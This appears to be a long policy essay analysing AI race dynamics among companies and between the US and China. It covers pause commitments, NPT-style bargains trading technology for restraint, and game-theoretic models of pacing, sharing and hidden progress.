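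The argument about time only works if the leader slows down when it is ahead. The most prominent promise to do something similar was in Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, which committed the company to pause development if its models were about to become more dangerous than its protections could handle. Anthropic dropped the commitment on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead."

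Anthropic's old commitment was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that allowed the company to lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent ones. They had already thought the company was unlikely to pause, and they note that it kept its existing protections in place. But according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

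Anthropic used to promise strong protections unless competitors fell short. Under the new policy, as Williams and Freund describe it, the company starts from a lower level and adds stronger protections only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic therefore still promises to use a clear lead to improve safety, but with several companies close to the frontier, it may never have one.

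This episode supports the argument that close races discourage caution, but it weakens the argument that a national lead gives companies room to slow down. Anthropic's fear of its competitors did make it less willing to promise caution. But the United States was months ahead of China at the time, and that lead did not make Anthropic feel free to wait. Each company decides for itself how fast to go, and one that pauses alone loses ground to other American companies, whatever China is doing.

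Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos two months later is a better example of using a lead, because it gave defenders time to repair their software. Anthropic says the makers of Firefox used the model to fix more security bugs in a month than they had fixed in all of 2025. But Anthropic delayed release, not development, and went on to build stronger models.

OpenAI, by contrast, used its head start with Astra to bring its plans forward. Even while ahead, it has argued against copyright rules on the grounds that they would hurt the United States in its race with China.

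Amodei's own expectations also seem modest. In January 2026 he wrote that substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable" and hoped only for a "slight moderation." By June, he was proposing a law that would require outside tests of the most powerful models for hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated research. The law would also let the government block any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Such a law could let the country use its lead to slow down, because no American company would gain by ignoring it. In January, however, he had complained that US policymakers had largely rejected even milder proposals.

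### Whether a lead would bring decisive power

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country should not race even if it cares only about itself. They count both speeding up one's own AI and slowing down a rival's as racing. The main supposed benefit of racing is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take control of everyone else. They accept that a very large lead might provide this, but doubt that a small one would.

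If AI develops through numbered levels of capability, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the leader may need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15 to gain decisive power. Supporters of racing tend to assume that at some level, a one-level lead is enough. But military strength still depends on large numbers of weapons, which take time to build. Catching up is also generally easier than advancing the frontier, partly because followers can distill the leader's models.

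Theft could also erase a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level protects against the most serious operations by well-resourced states. They put AI companies at level two or three and doubt that quick fixes could get them to level four or five. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic now treats level four as a recommendation for the whole industry instead of promising to reach it unilaterally. This weaker commitment to protecting its lead came in the same policy change that removed its promise to pause.

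If theft failed and the gap kept growing, a rival might sabotage the leader's data centers or attack them before it was too late. Even China Books Review, which supports keeping the US advantage, acknowledges that the further behind China believes it is, the more reason it has for sabotage.

These doubts partly weaken each other. A rival has less reason to risk war over a lead that is easy to erase or too small to bring decisive power. But a rival might still attack if it wrongly expects the leader to become unbeatable.

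Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoffs like those in the earlier example of two states that can hurry or be careful. At first, each state gets 3 points if both are careful and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the 2 to 1 because a race increases the risk of catastrophe, and the 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring decisive power. With these changes, a state gains nothing by racing against a careful rival, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

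That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because racing never gives a state less than being careful does, and it gives 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. A state unsure what its rival will do would still be better off racing, unless racing alone were worth less than 3.

Their stronger point is that a state's choice influences its rival's. Suppose the rival has a 20% chance of racing if the state is careful and an 80% chance if the state races. Being careful is worth 2.4 points on average (80% of 3), while racing is worth 1.4 (20% of 3 plus 80% of 1). Even with the original prize of 4, racing would be worth 1.6. The percentages are invented, but they show that the case against racing depends less on the size of the prize than on whether restraint makes the rival more careful.

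Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think China would slow down if the United States did, partly because they see little evidence that China was racing toward AGI in 2025. But Amodei told Schneider that the two countries would race as fast as they could by default. Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips. The spending shows that China wants to be strong in AI, but it doesn't show how China would respond if the United States slowed down.

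### How supporters of a lead reply

Anthropic thinks a lead can be worthwhile without bringing world domination. It describes AI as a contest with no finish line, in which the leader has more influence over the rules. Amodei argues that a temporary lead could also grow if AI systems help to build better ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that the resulting rapid progress would also make AI harder for people to control, in which case no country would have the advantage.

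Supporters see the risk of theft as a reason for better security. They also think chip controls limit what a thief can do. Amodei told Schneider that a country with enough chips can "make model after model," whereas theft yields only one. But a thief with fewer chips could still use a stolen model against selected targets, such as an enemy's power grid.

Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. It might once it exists, but the risk of sabotage may be greater earlier, while a rival can still prevent that advantage.

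A government that went further and led the race itself would face many of these problems together. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a US project to gain control over AI development worldwide, based on writings by Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The government would have to:

- stay ahead of other countries;
- keep advanced AI from terrorists;
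- avoid war;
- overcome any limits in hardware or software;
- keep control of its AI;
- turn its technical lead into decisive power;
- prevent anyone at home from using the project to seize power.

Even if each task had a 90% chance of success and the chances were independent, the government would have less than a 50% chance of completing all seven. Barnett and Scher judge the project unacceptably dangerous and would rather prepare for an international halt. Amodei's coalition is less ambitious, since its members would keep authority over their own affairs, but it would still have to complete most of the same tasks.

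### What each side would have to show

To make the argument about time convincing, supporters would have to say in advance how large a lead would trigger a delay, how long it would last, and who would enforce it. Anthropic's promise to add protections when it has a "clear lead" would be easier to judge if it included a number. A national delay would have to bind every American company. If the gap with China grew to nine months, as one November report suggested it might, and companies spent no longer on testing, that would be strong evidence that they do not use a lead this way.

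Supporters of simultaneous release would have to show that companies with equal capabilities are more careful than a company that is months ahead. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is a problem for their case, because Anthropic cited close competition as the reason. They can reply that Anthropic's competitors were still developing AI in secret and could gain a private lead. That reply works only if companies would become more cautious once they could see each other's research and no longer gained much by being first.

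## The case for trading some technology for restraint

A leader could also give its rival some useful technology in return for a promise to stay out of the most dangerous research. The rival would remain behind. This middle position borrows from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most of the world's countries renounced nuclear weapons and were promised a share in civilian nuclear technology.

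### What the nuclear treaty trades

The NPT, in force since 1970, has different rules for two groups of countries. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may not help anyone else get one, and they promise to negotiate toward disarmament, with no deadline. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV gives them the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Any member may withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

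IAEA inspectors cannot punish violators, but *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the agency's board can refer a suspected violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or approve military action. Iran has at times threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to deter Britain, France and Germany from bringing back UN sanctions, though the threat failed.

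By the end of 1966, Washington and Moscow had agreed only that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons technology from spreading. Countries without the weapons objected to joining a two-class system without getting anything in return, and some of them were advanced enough to build a bomb within years. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes how the superpowers then revised the draft to guarantee access to peaceful nuclear technology. The UN General Assembly approved the revised treaty in June 1968.

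Dane Swango, a scholar whom Stafford and Trager cite, doubts that the United States meant this as a trade. It had not committed to helping countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and it was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. But he also reports that many governments said they could not join unless they received something.

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could grow enormously within a decade. There are nine today, though about 40 countries could build the weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries also rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Scholars also dispute whether civilian nuclear help brought some countries closer to a bomb.

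The NPT is a weaker precedent for a contest between the two leading powers. The United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads until the late 1980s, so the treaty restrained other countries much more than it restrained them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND that the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. The closest AI equivalent might be a deal in which the United States and China together hold back everyone else. If the United States offered China such a deal, China would have to accept the lower rank, which the Soviet Union never did under the NPT.

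### A model of the trade

Stafford and Trager use game theory to ask whether two rival states could keep such a bargain with nobody to enforce it. Their paper, which the Centre for the Governance of AI hosts, is a preliminary draft. In the model, each state has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the leader starts at least one discovery ahead. At some unknown point, a discovery will turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough so large that the race is over. Until then, each period goes as follows:

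1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. Both states learn what happened, including whether anyone has reached transformative AI.
4. If nobody has, the state that is ahead decides how much knowledge to give the other.

The leader gets the full value of a discovery in each later period until the other state has it too, after which each gets half. The first state to reach transformative AI also gets a prize in every later period, while the loser incurs a penalty.

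Under the deal, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps transformative AI to itself. If the leader ever fails to share as agreed, or the follower does research, the deal ends for good and they go back to racing. Game theorists call this kind of threat a grim trigger.

The leader benefits because it is certain to win. The follower gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because the follower uses only technology that the leader has already tested.

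In the paper's main numerical example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. Payoffs in the next period count 95% as much as payoffs now. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period. The winner of the race gains 1 per period and the other state loses 4. Each state that does research creates accident risks that lower both states' payoffs by an average of 0.25 each per period.

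The last column of the table below gives results reported by Stafford and Trager. The other figures follow from their payoffs and use the cost of one period's research as the unit.

| Gap, in discoveries | Follower's chance of winning an all-out race | What the follower gains by keeping the deal | What the leader gains by sharing after a discovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.1 | The follower races |
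| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 | The deal holds |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 | The leader stops sharing |

The leader and the follower both accept the deal only when the gap between them is 2, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. With a gap of 1, the follower has too good a chance of winning to give up. With a gap of 3, the follower would happily accept, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share a discovery, since it would lose half of that discovery's value in every later period.

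The model therefore counts against closing the gap. If the leader gave the follower everything, the two states would have equal chances of winning. Racing would then be worth about 12.9 to each, while the follower's part in the deal is worth −2.4, so neither would agree to follow, though both would want to lead.

Full sharing removes the bargain in this model but leaves the prize for winning, because the game ends when one state reaches transformative AI. Supporters of simultaneous release can reasonably answer that a plan to share the final breakthrough too would shrink that prize. The model gives no reason to think such a plan would fail, though it suggests that sharing everything except the last step could be worse than sharing less.

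### When a larger gap helps

The right gap between leader and follower depends heavily on how much ordinary AI advances are worth. If they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up on its own, since research costs more than it brings in. A bigger lead then makes a race less likely, as supporters of keeping the American lead would hope. If ordinary advances are worth a great deal, no gap prevents a race. The Goldilocks effect appears when their value is between these extremes.

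Such a trade also requires the leader to believe that losing the race would be very harmful. Stafford and Trager repeat their example with a penalty for losing of 1 instead of 4. Whatever the gap between leader and follower, the follower is now willing to accept the deal, but the leader refuses to share because it has less to fear from a race.

AI already earns so much money that a distant follower seems unlikely to give up. It is much harder to tell whether the real gap is too small, too large or about right, because the model measures the gap in discoveries, and nobody knows how many fit into the four to eight months between American and Chinese public models. Stafford and Trager set this measurement problem aside, but suggest that the leader could share all its research up to a certain date. The date would matter a lot, because with a six-month gap, sharing only research more than a year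 old would give the follower almost nothing new.

The model also omits war and sabotage, which Stafford and Trager leave for later work. This is serious because the follower is agreeing to lose. With a gap of 2, it accepts a deal worth −2.4 only because racing would be worth −4.7. A real state facing those two prospects might look for another option, such as attacking the leader's data centers. So the model shows how a trade could bring race stability, but not whether it would bring crisis stability.

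### Why paying the follower may not work

If the leader kept its technology and instead paid the follower all at once to stay out of the race, the follower could take the money and start racing.

Regular payments have a different problem. While the follower does no research, the leader pulls further ahead and so has less and less reason to keep paying. Suppose the leader would stop paying once the gap reached 5. When the gap is 4, the follower knows that the payments are about to stop and that its chances in a race will only get worse, so it starts racing. The leader expects this and has no reason to pay at 4 either. The same reasoning then applies at 3, and so on down to the first payment.

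The central claim of *The IAEA Solution* is that sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the follower can still threaten to start racing again. The gap between leader and follower is the same after ten years as at the start, so the leader has the same reason to keep its word.

Payment can work when discoveries are rare, because the follower can expect many years of payments before the gap grows too wide. For some parameter values in the model, only payment works. Sharing has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far away. The first condition fits 2026 well, but many people in the industry would dispute that transformative AI is still far away.

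Access through an interface seems closer to compensation for restraint than to sharing knowledge, because the follower does not learn how to build the model. The same seems true of China Books Review's proposal to search Chinese companies' software with Mythos. The United States could withdraw either kind of help, so a Chinese negotiator could doubt that the help would continue once the American lead had grown.

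Either side might also cheat. Stafford and Trager first let the follower do research in secret while it continues to receive technology. The follower can't openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose its research. The deal still holds for some parameter values, especially if transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are very damaging. They then let the leader hide its discoveries, so the follower can't tell when the leader owes it something. The leader instead hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. This can also work, but it can break down if the leader is unlucky and finds nothing for several periods. The gap then closes, the leader has nothing to hand over, and the follower can't distinguish that from cheating. Stafford and Trager test these two kinds of secrecy separately, but real rivals would have to worry about both at once.

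### Sharing benefits without sharing power

Several proposals would offer other countries the benefits of AI in return for accepting rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses an international agency that would monitor AI projects and promote access to AI. Such an agency could start small. The IAEA's safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and later grew into today's intrusive inspections. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also uses the NPT's conditional access as a model. Under its proposal, chips would automatically keep logs for inspectors, and violations would bring a graduated response.

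These plans require some way to separate the benefits of AI from the power it brings. For nuclear technology, inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. The separation is imperfect because the same centrifuges can produce both.

AI has no comparable number. A model that helps a chemist find a medicine may also help someone make a poison, so it would be hard for an agreement to divide AI by purpose, allowing medicine and forbidding weapons. Stafford and Trager's model avoids this problem by dividing knowledge by age. It places all discoveries in a single sequence that ends in transformative AI, and the follower receives the older ones. A cutoff date would be easier to write into an agreement than a list of purposes, but the follower would still receive dangerous capabilities later.

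The safest things to share are probably finished results, such as a vaccine that AI helped design or a patch for a software flaw. Sharing access to a model through an interface is riskier, and sharing chips is riskier still, because a data center built to serve hospitals could later train a military model. But even harmless benefits can shift the balance of power, because a country that grows richer with AI can buy more chips and weapons. In Stafford and Trager's example, the leader loses 0.45 per period on every discovery it shares because it no longer has that discovery to itself.

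If a leader removes everything useful to a rival from its offer, the rival has much less reason to accept. China could buy medicines or develop them itself, so it would be very unlikely to give up frontier AI to get them. Smaller countries with no realistic chance of building frontier models might accept much less, as many non-nuclear countries did under the NPT. Benefit-sharing therefore looks more promising for stopping the spread of frontier AI to new countries than for stabilizing competition between the leading rivals.

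Safety techniques may be an exception. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that sharing them with a rival would signal a wish to cooperate and avoid a race. It cites the example of the United States, which shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. If one country learned how to keep advanced AI under control, others would probably want to copy it. But safety techniques are not entirely separate from capabilities, because a method that makes AI obey its owner also makes it more useful to an owner with bad intentions.

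### Stopping at the same point

Rivals could also reach parity by agreeing to stop at the same level, without giving each other anything. A draft treaty of November 2025 to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence takes this idea furthest. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban research that leads toward superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI. The drafters believe that developers are not on track to learn to control superintelligence before they build it, and that governments could support a halt even if they don't share that worry.

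Two evenly matched rivals will want to halt only if they expect racing to do enough harm. In Stafford and Trager's main example, both would rather race, because racing is worth 12.9 to each and stopping permanently brings no new benefit. If the expected harm from accidents were about three and a half times as high, racing would be worth no more than stopping. People who fear extinction would estimate the harm to be far higher than that, but a government that expects only ordinary accidents would not sign an agreement to stop.

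Many people who build AI have asked for something milder. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* later counted more than 1,300 signers, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. The statement calls for an international effort and concerns AI that automates AI research. The signers did not promise to slow down themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gave the reason: no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

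In January, Amodei had hoped for no more than a slight moderation, but in September his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lays out a plan in three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Democratic governments and industry would then govern the pace of AI together. Finally, the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

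In that last step, China would cooperate on safety while the United States continues to deny it chips. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the follower at least gets technology in return for its restraint. China might still agree because it fears losing control of AI, but Amodei's plan is an attempt to slow AI development without closing the gap between the two countries. The think tank IFP recommends a more modest start, in which the two countries use their existing AI dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance.

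A similar suspicion arises between companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. If every company slowed by the same proportion, Anthropic would stay in front. Karpf also notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably, so at least some of Anthropic's competitors did not see the proposal mainly as a trick to keep them behind.

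### Agreed limits and how to measure them

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Laboratories would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, raise those limits over time, and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) read the proposal as a fancy way to have no limits at all.

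Unlike a proportional slowdown, a fixed limit can erase the leader's advantage. Suppose one company is 8 points ahead of another on a capability index, both gain 14 points a year, and the limit is 7 points above the leader. The leader reaches it in six months. Unless the leader shows that its safeguards are good enough to go on, the follower catches up about seven months later, even though the leader has shared no discoveries. If each company may pass the limit as soon as its own safeguards are ready, a new gap opens. Companies would then compete partly on safety, which could be an improvement, but they would also want their safeguards to pass easily.

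Any such limit needs a metric. Eight days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that better prediction underlies most progress in AI. He published OpenAI's own measurements and acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

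Anthropic responded on December 4, when Kaplan (2026) published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. This is a small example of one rival disclosing something valuable and another matching it within two weeks, though the companies revealed their progress but not their methods.

Kaplan nevertheless doubts that perplexity can serve as a limit by itself. Companies measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing well on tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Kaplan argues that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories to do more reinforcement learning.

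Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, from the recent 14 index points a year to about 7. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies would move money and staff into methods the cap did not cover.

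Those methods would also determine which company was ahead. Two companies could have models with the same perplexity, but one could have a much more capable product because its reinforcement learning was much better. An agreement that held both to the same perplexity would leave that gap in place, and each company would have a reason to keep its training methods secret.

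## Do tied rivals race less? What the formal models show

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), is the simplest recent attempt to model when rivals would hold back. Two countries each choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country reaches AGI first. It receives A, and the other receives B, the value of adopting a technology that someone else invented. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to reflect the added danger.

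The table shows what one country can expect in an example where A = 10, B = 2, c = 1 and x = 0.3.

| | Rival keeps the baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country keeps the baseline pace** | 0.5A + 0.5B = 6 | xA + (1 − x)B − c = 3.4 |
| **Country accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c = 6.6 | 0.5A + 0.5B − c = 5 |

Each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 5, though both would prefer 6. This happens whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, meaning that the improvement in a country's odds, multiplied by how much more first place is worth than second, exceeds the shared loss. Here 0.2 × 8 is 1.6, which is greater than 1.

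If c is larger, each country wants to do what the other does. The game therefore has two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices that neither country would change alone. Either both keep the baseline pace or both accelerate.

Abraham and colleagues do not discuss giving a rival the technology, but their condition suggests that simultaneous release would raise B toward A. This is an inference from their model. If sharing raises B from 2 to 6, a country gets 7.8 by accelerating alone and 8 if both keep the baseline pace, so a country that trusts its rival to keep that pace has no reason to hurry. Any B above 5 would have the same effect.

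A country that expects its rival to accelerate would still do better by accelerating too (7 instead of 6.2). Even if B equaled A, the country would gain nothing by holding back, because its rival's acceleration would already have imposed the loss c on both. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its theory of the race on this point. A catastrophe that hurts both sides equally, whoever causes it, cancels out when a country compares going first with going second, so the country's choice depends on its fear of being second. The theory is convincing only if one country's restraint would do little to reduce the total danger.

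Sharing AGI would also not change what countries earn from AI before AGI arrives. In a version of the RAND model with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any round, and each country earns income from its existing AI until then. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in a given round. Even with B equal to A, a country would gain by accelerating if that raised its income per round by more than about 0.11, a ninth of the shared cost. AI companies already earn a great deal from each new model, so a promise to share only AGI would probably not slow them much.

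### When nobody can get ahead

Gan (2026) models simultaneous release directly in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three companies divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research on more capable models. They pass through a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research time to accumulate, but going faster improves a company's odds of a commercial prize. Each month of head start raises its odds against a rival by about 8%.

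| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Every finding published at once, or one rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule for all, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
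| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then sets how strongly the prize motivates companies so that they choose to race that fast. The model's results are the differences between that row and the others.

Publication reduces the safety gain a company requires before it will accept a month's delay. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, on which 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A racing company accepts another month's delay only if it lowers that hazard by at least 0.083. Of this, 0.075 comes from competition for the prize, 0.005 from each company counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 0.0025 from ordinary impatience. If every finding reaches every company immediately, no company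 can get ahead and each one's research advances a shared frontier, so only the 0.0025 from impatience remains.

This is the strongest formal support for simultaneous release, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. At 0.06%, companies would use about one chip in 1,700 for capability research. They slow down that much partly because Gan leaves customer income out of their payoffs, so they lose almost nothing by delaying. The benefit is also smaller when racing is less dangerous. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

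Publication also has to be immediate and complete. A company that kept a four-month head start, roughly the internal lag estimated earlier for Anthropic's models, would have 35% better odds of beating each rival than if they were level. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings without publishing their own. The companies in the model also all have the same computing power, so none can pull ahead by buying more chips.

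Partial sharing might even be worse than none. If it brought a fourth company to the frontier but all four kept their later findings private, the chance of catastrophe in the model would be 81% instead of 75%. One company slowing down alone would help only a little. If it cut its capability research to 0.06%, its two rivals would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%.

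Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going faster.

### Two companies that can react to each other

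The companies in Gan's model choose one level of effort and stick to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

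There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits forever, and that risk stays the same or rises as the company moves further past the threshold. Until a disaster happens, each company earns a profit of e^(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability), where β is smaller than α, so a company's own progress raises its profit more than equal progress by its rival lowers it.

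Companies that are pacing advance exactly as fast as the threshold. Whether they do so depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual, changing rate. There are three cases:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β), companies race.** This cutoff is the extra profit growth that both enjoy if they race together instead of pacing together. If the danger is smaller than that, even two companies that trusted each other completely would rather race.
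- **Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.** Each company will pace if it expects the other to, and race if it expects the other to race.
- **Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.** This cutoff is the profit growth that a company gives up by pacing while its rival races on. If the danger is greater, slowing down pays even when the rival won't.

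Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0 and so is the middle case. If the companies start level at the safety threshold, pacing together is worth 0.400 to each per unit of current profit, and racing together is worth 0.345. Both prefer pacing together, but if each expects the other to race, both race, so being tied does not determine whether they pace or race.

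Faster progress on safety, greater danger and more patient companies all make pacing easier to sustain. But if the danger rises steadily with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

### What it costs the leader to let a rival catch up

Suppose one of these companies is at the safety threshold and the other is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to the threshold's pace, the follower catches up. If the follower then keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if the leader had raced from the start. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader refuse to slow down if it is sure that its rival will never stop racing.

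If the follower instead slowed down after catching up, the leader's slowdown would be worth about 0.370. So a leader that could react at once to the follower would do better to slow down if it believed there was at least a 17% chance that the follower would too.

Giving the follower the technology produces the same tie at a greater cost to the leader. A lead of G multiplies the leader's profit by e^(βG), so closing the gap immediately multiplies it by e^(−βG). With G at 0.1 and β at 1, the leader's profit falls by about 9.5%. The next table compares the choices. Fudenberg and Koh report the values for racing on and for slowing down against a rival that never stops, and the other values follow from their formulas.

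| What the leader does | Value if the rival paces once level | Value if the rival always races | Chance of pacing that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races on and keeps its lead | 0.345 | 0.345 | – |
| Slows down until the rival catches up | 0.370 | 0.340 | 17% |
| Hands over the technology at once | 0.362 | 0.312 | 66% |

The leader does better by slowing down because it keeps part of its lead for a while and avoids danger in the meantime. If the gap were larger than about 0.15, handing over the technology would leave the leader worse off, even if the follower were certain to pace itself afterwards. Slowing down would remain worthwhile up to a gap of about 0.29.

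These numbers are only illustrative. In the example, companies discount future profit at a rate of 3 per unit of time. If real companies discount at 10% a year, a gap of 0.1 would mean three years of racing, and at 50% a year it would mean about seven months. But the ordering is informative. For a leader that wants mutual restraint, giving its technology away would require much more trust in its rival than slowing down and letting the rival catch up.

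The follower has reason to hurry because, if it slowed down while behind, the leader would have to wait longer for a tie and would be less willing to wait. In the equilibrium with pacing, the follower therefore races until it catches up. An observer could easily mistake this for a refusal to cooperate.

### How hidden progress undermines restraint

Companies can respond to each other's capabilities only if they know about them. Fudenberg and Koh add an internal lag, L, between when a company develops a new capability and when it deploys it, which is when its rival can see it. A company that has agreed to pace can now race in secret for that long. By the time its rival notices, the company is (1 − g)L ahead, and it keeps that lead if the rival then races too.

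When the danger is moderate, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than a critical value. With less danger, pacing is not an equilibrium at any lag, and with enough danger it can be one at every lag. If the rate of disaster above the threshold is constant and the other numbers are the same as before, the critical lag is about 0.61 at a disaster rate of 0.9. At a rate of 0.6 it is only about 0.09, because a smaller advantage is enough to tempt a company that fears disaster less. Racing is also always an equilibrium, so a short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

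Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could work inside companies and report on their unreleased models. This would shorten the lag without giving anyone the models. Letting rivals learn about new models at the same time may therefore provide much of the stability people hope for from simultaneous release, while the leader gives up much less.

The analysis probably understates the problem in one respect, because it treats a hidden model as earning nothing and endangering nobody until its maker deploys it. Companies already use unreleased models to build the next ones, so a real cheating company's lead could grow faster than (1 − g)L, and the hidden model might cause an accident before anyone outside the company knew about it.

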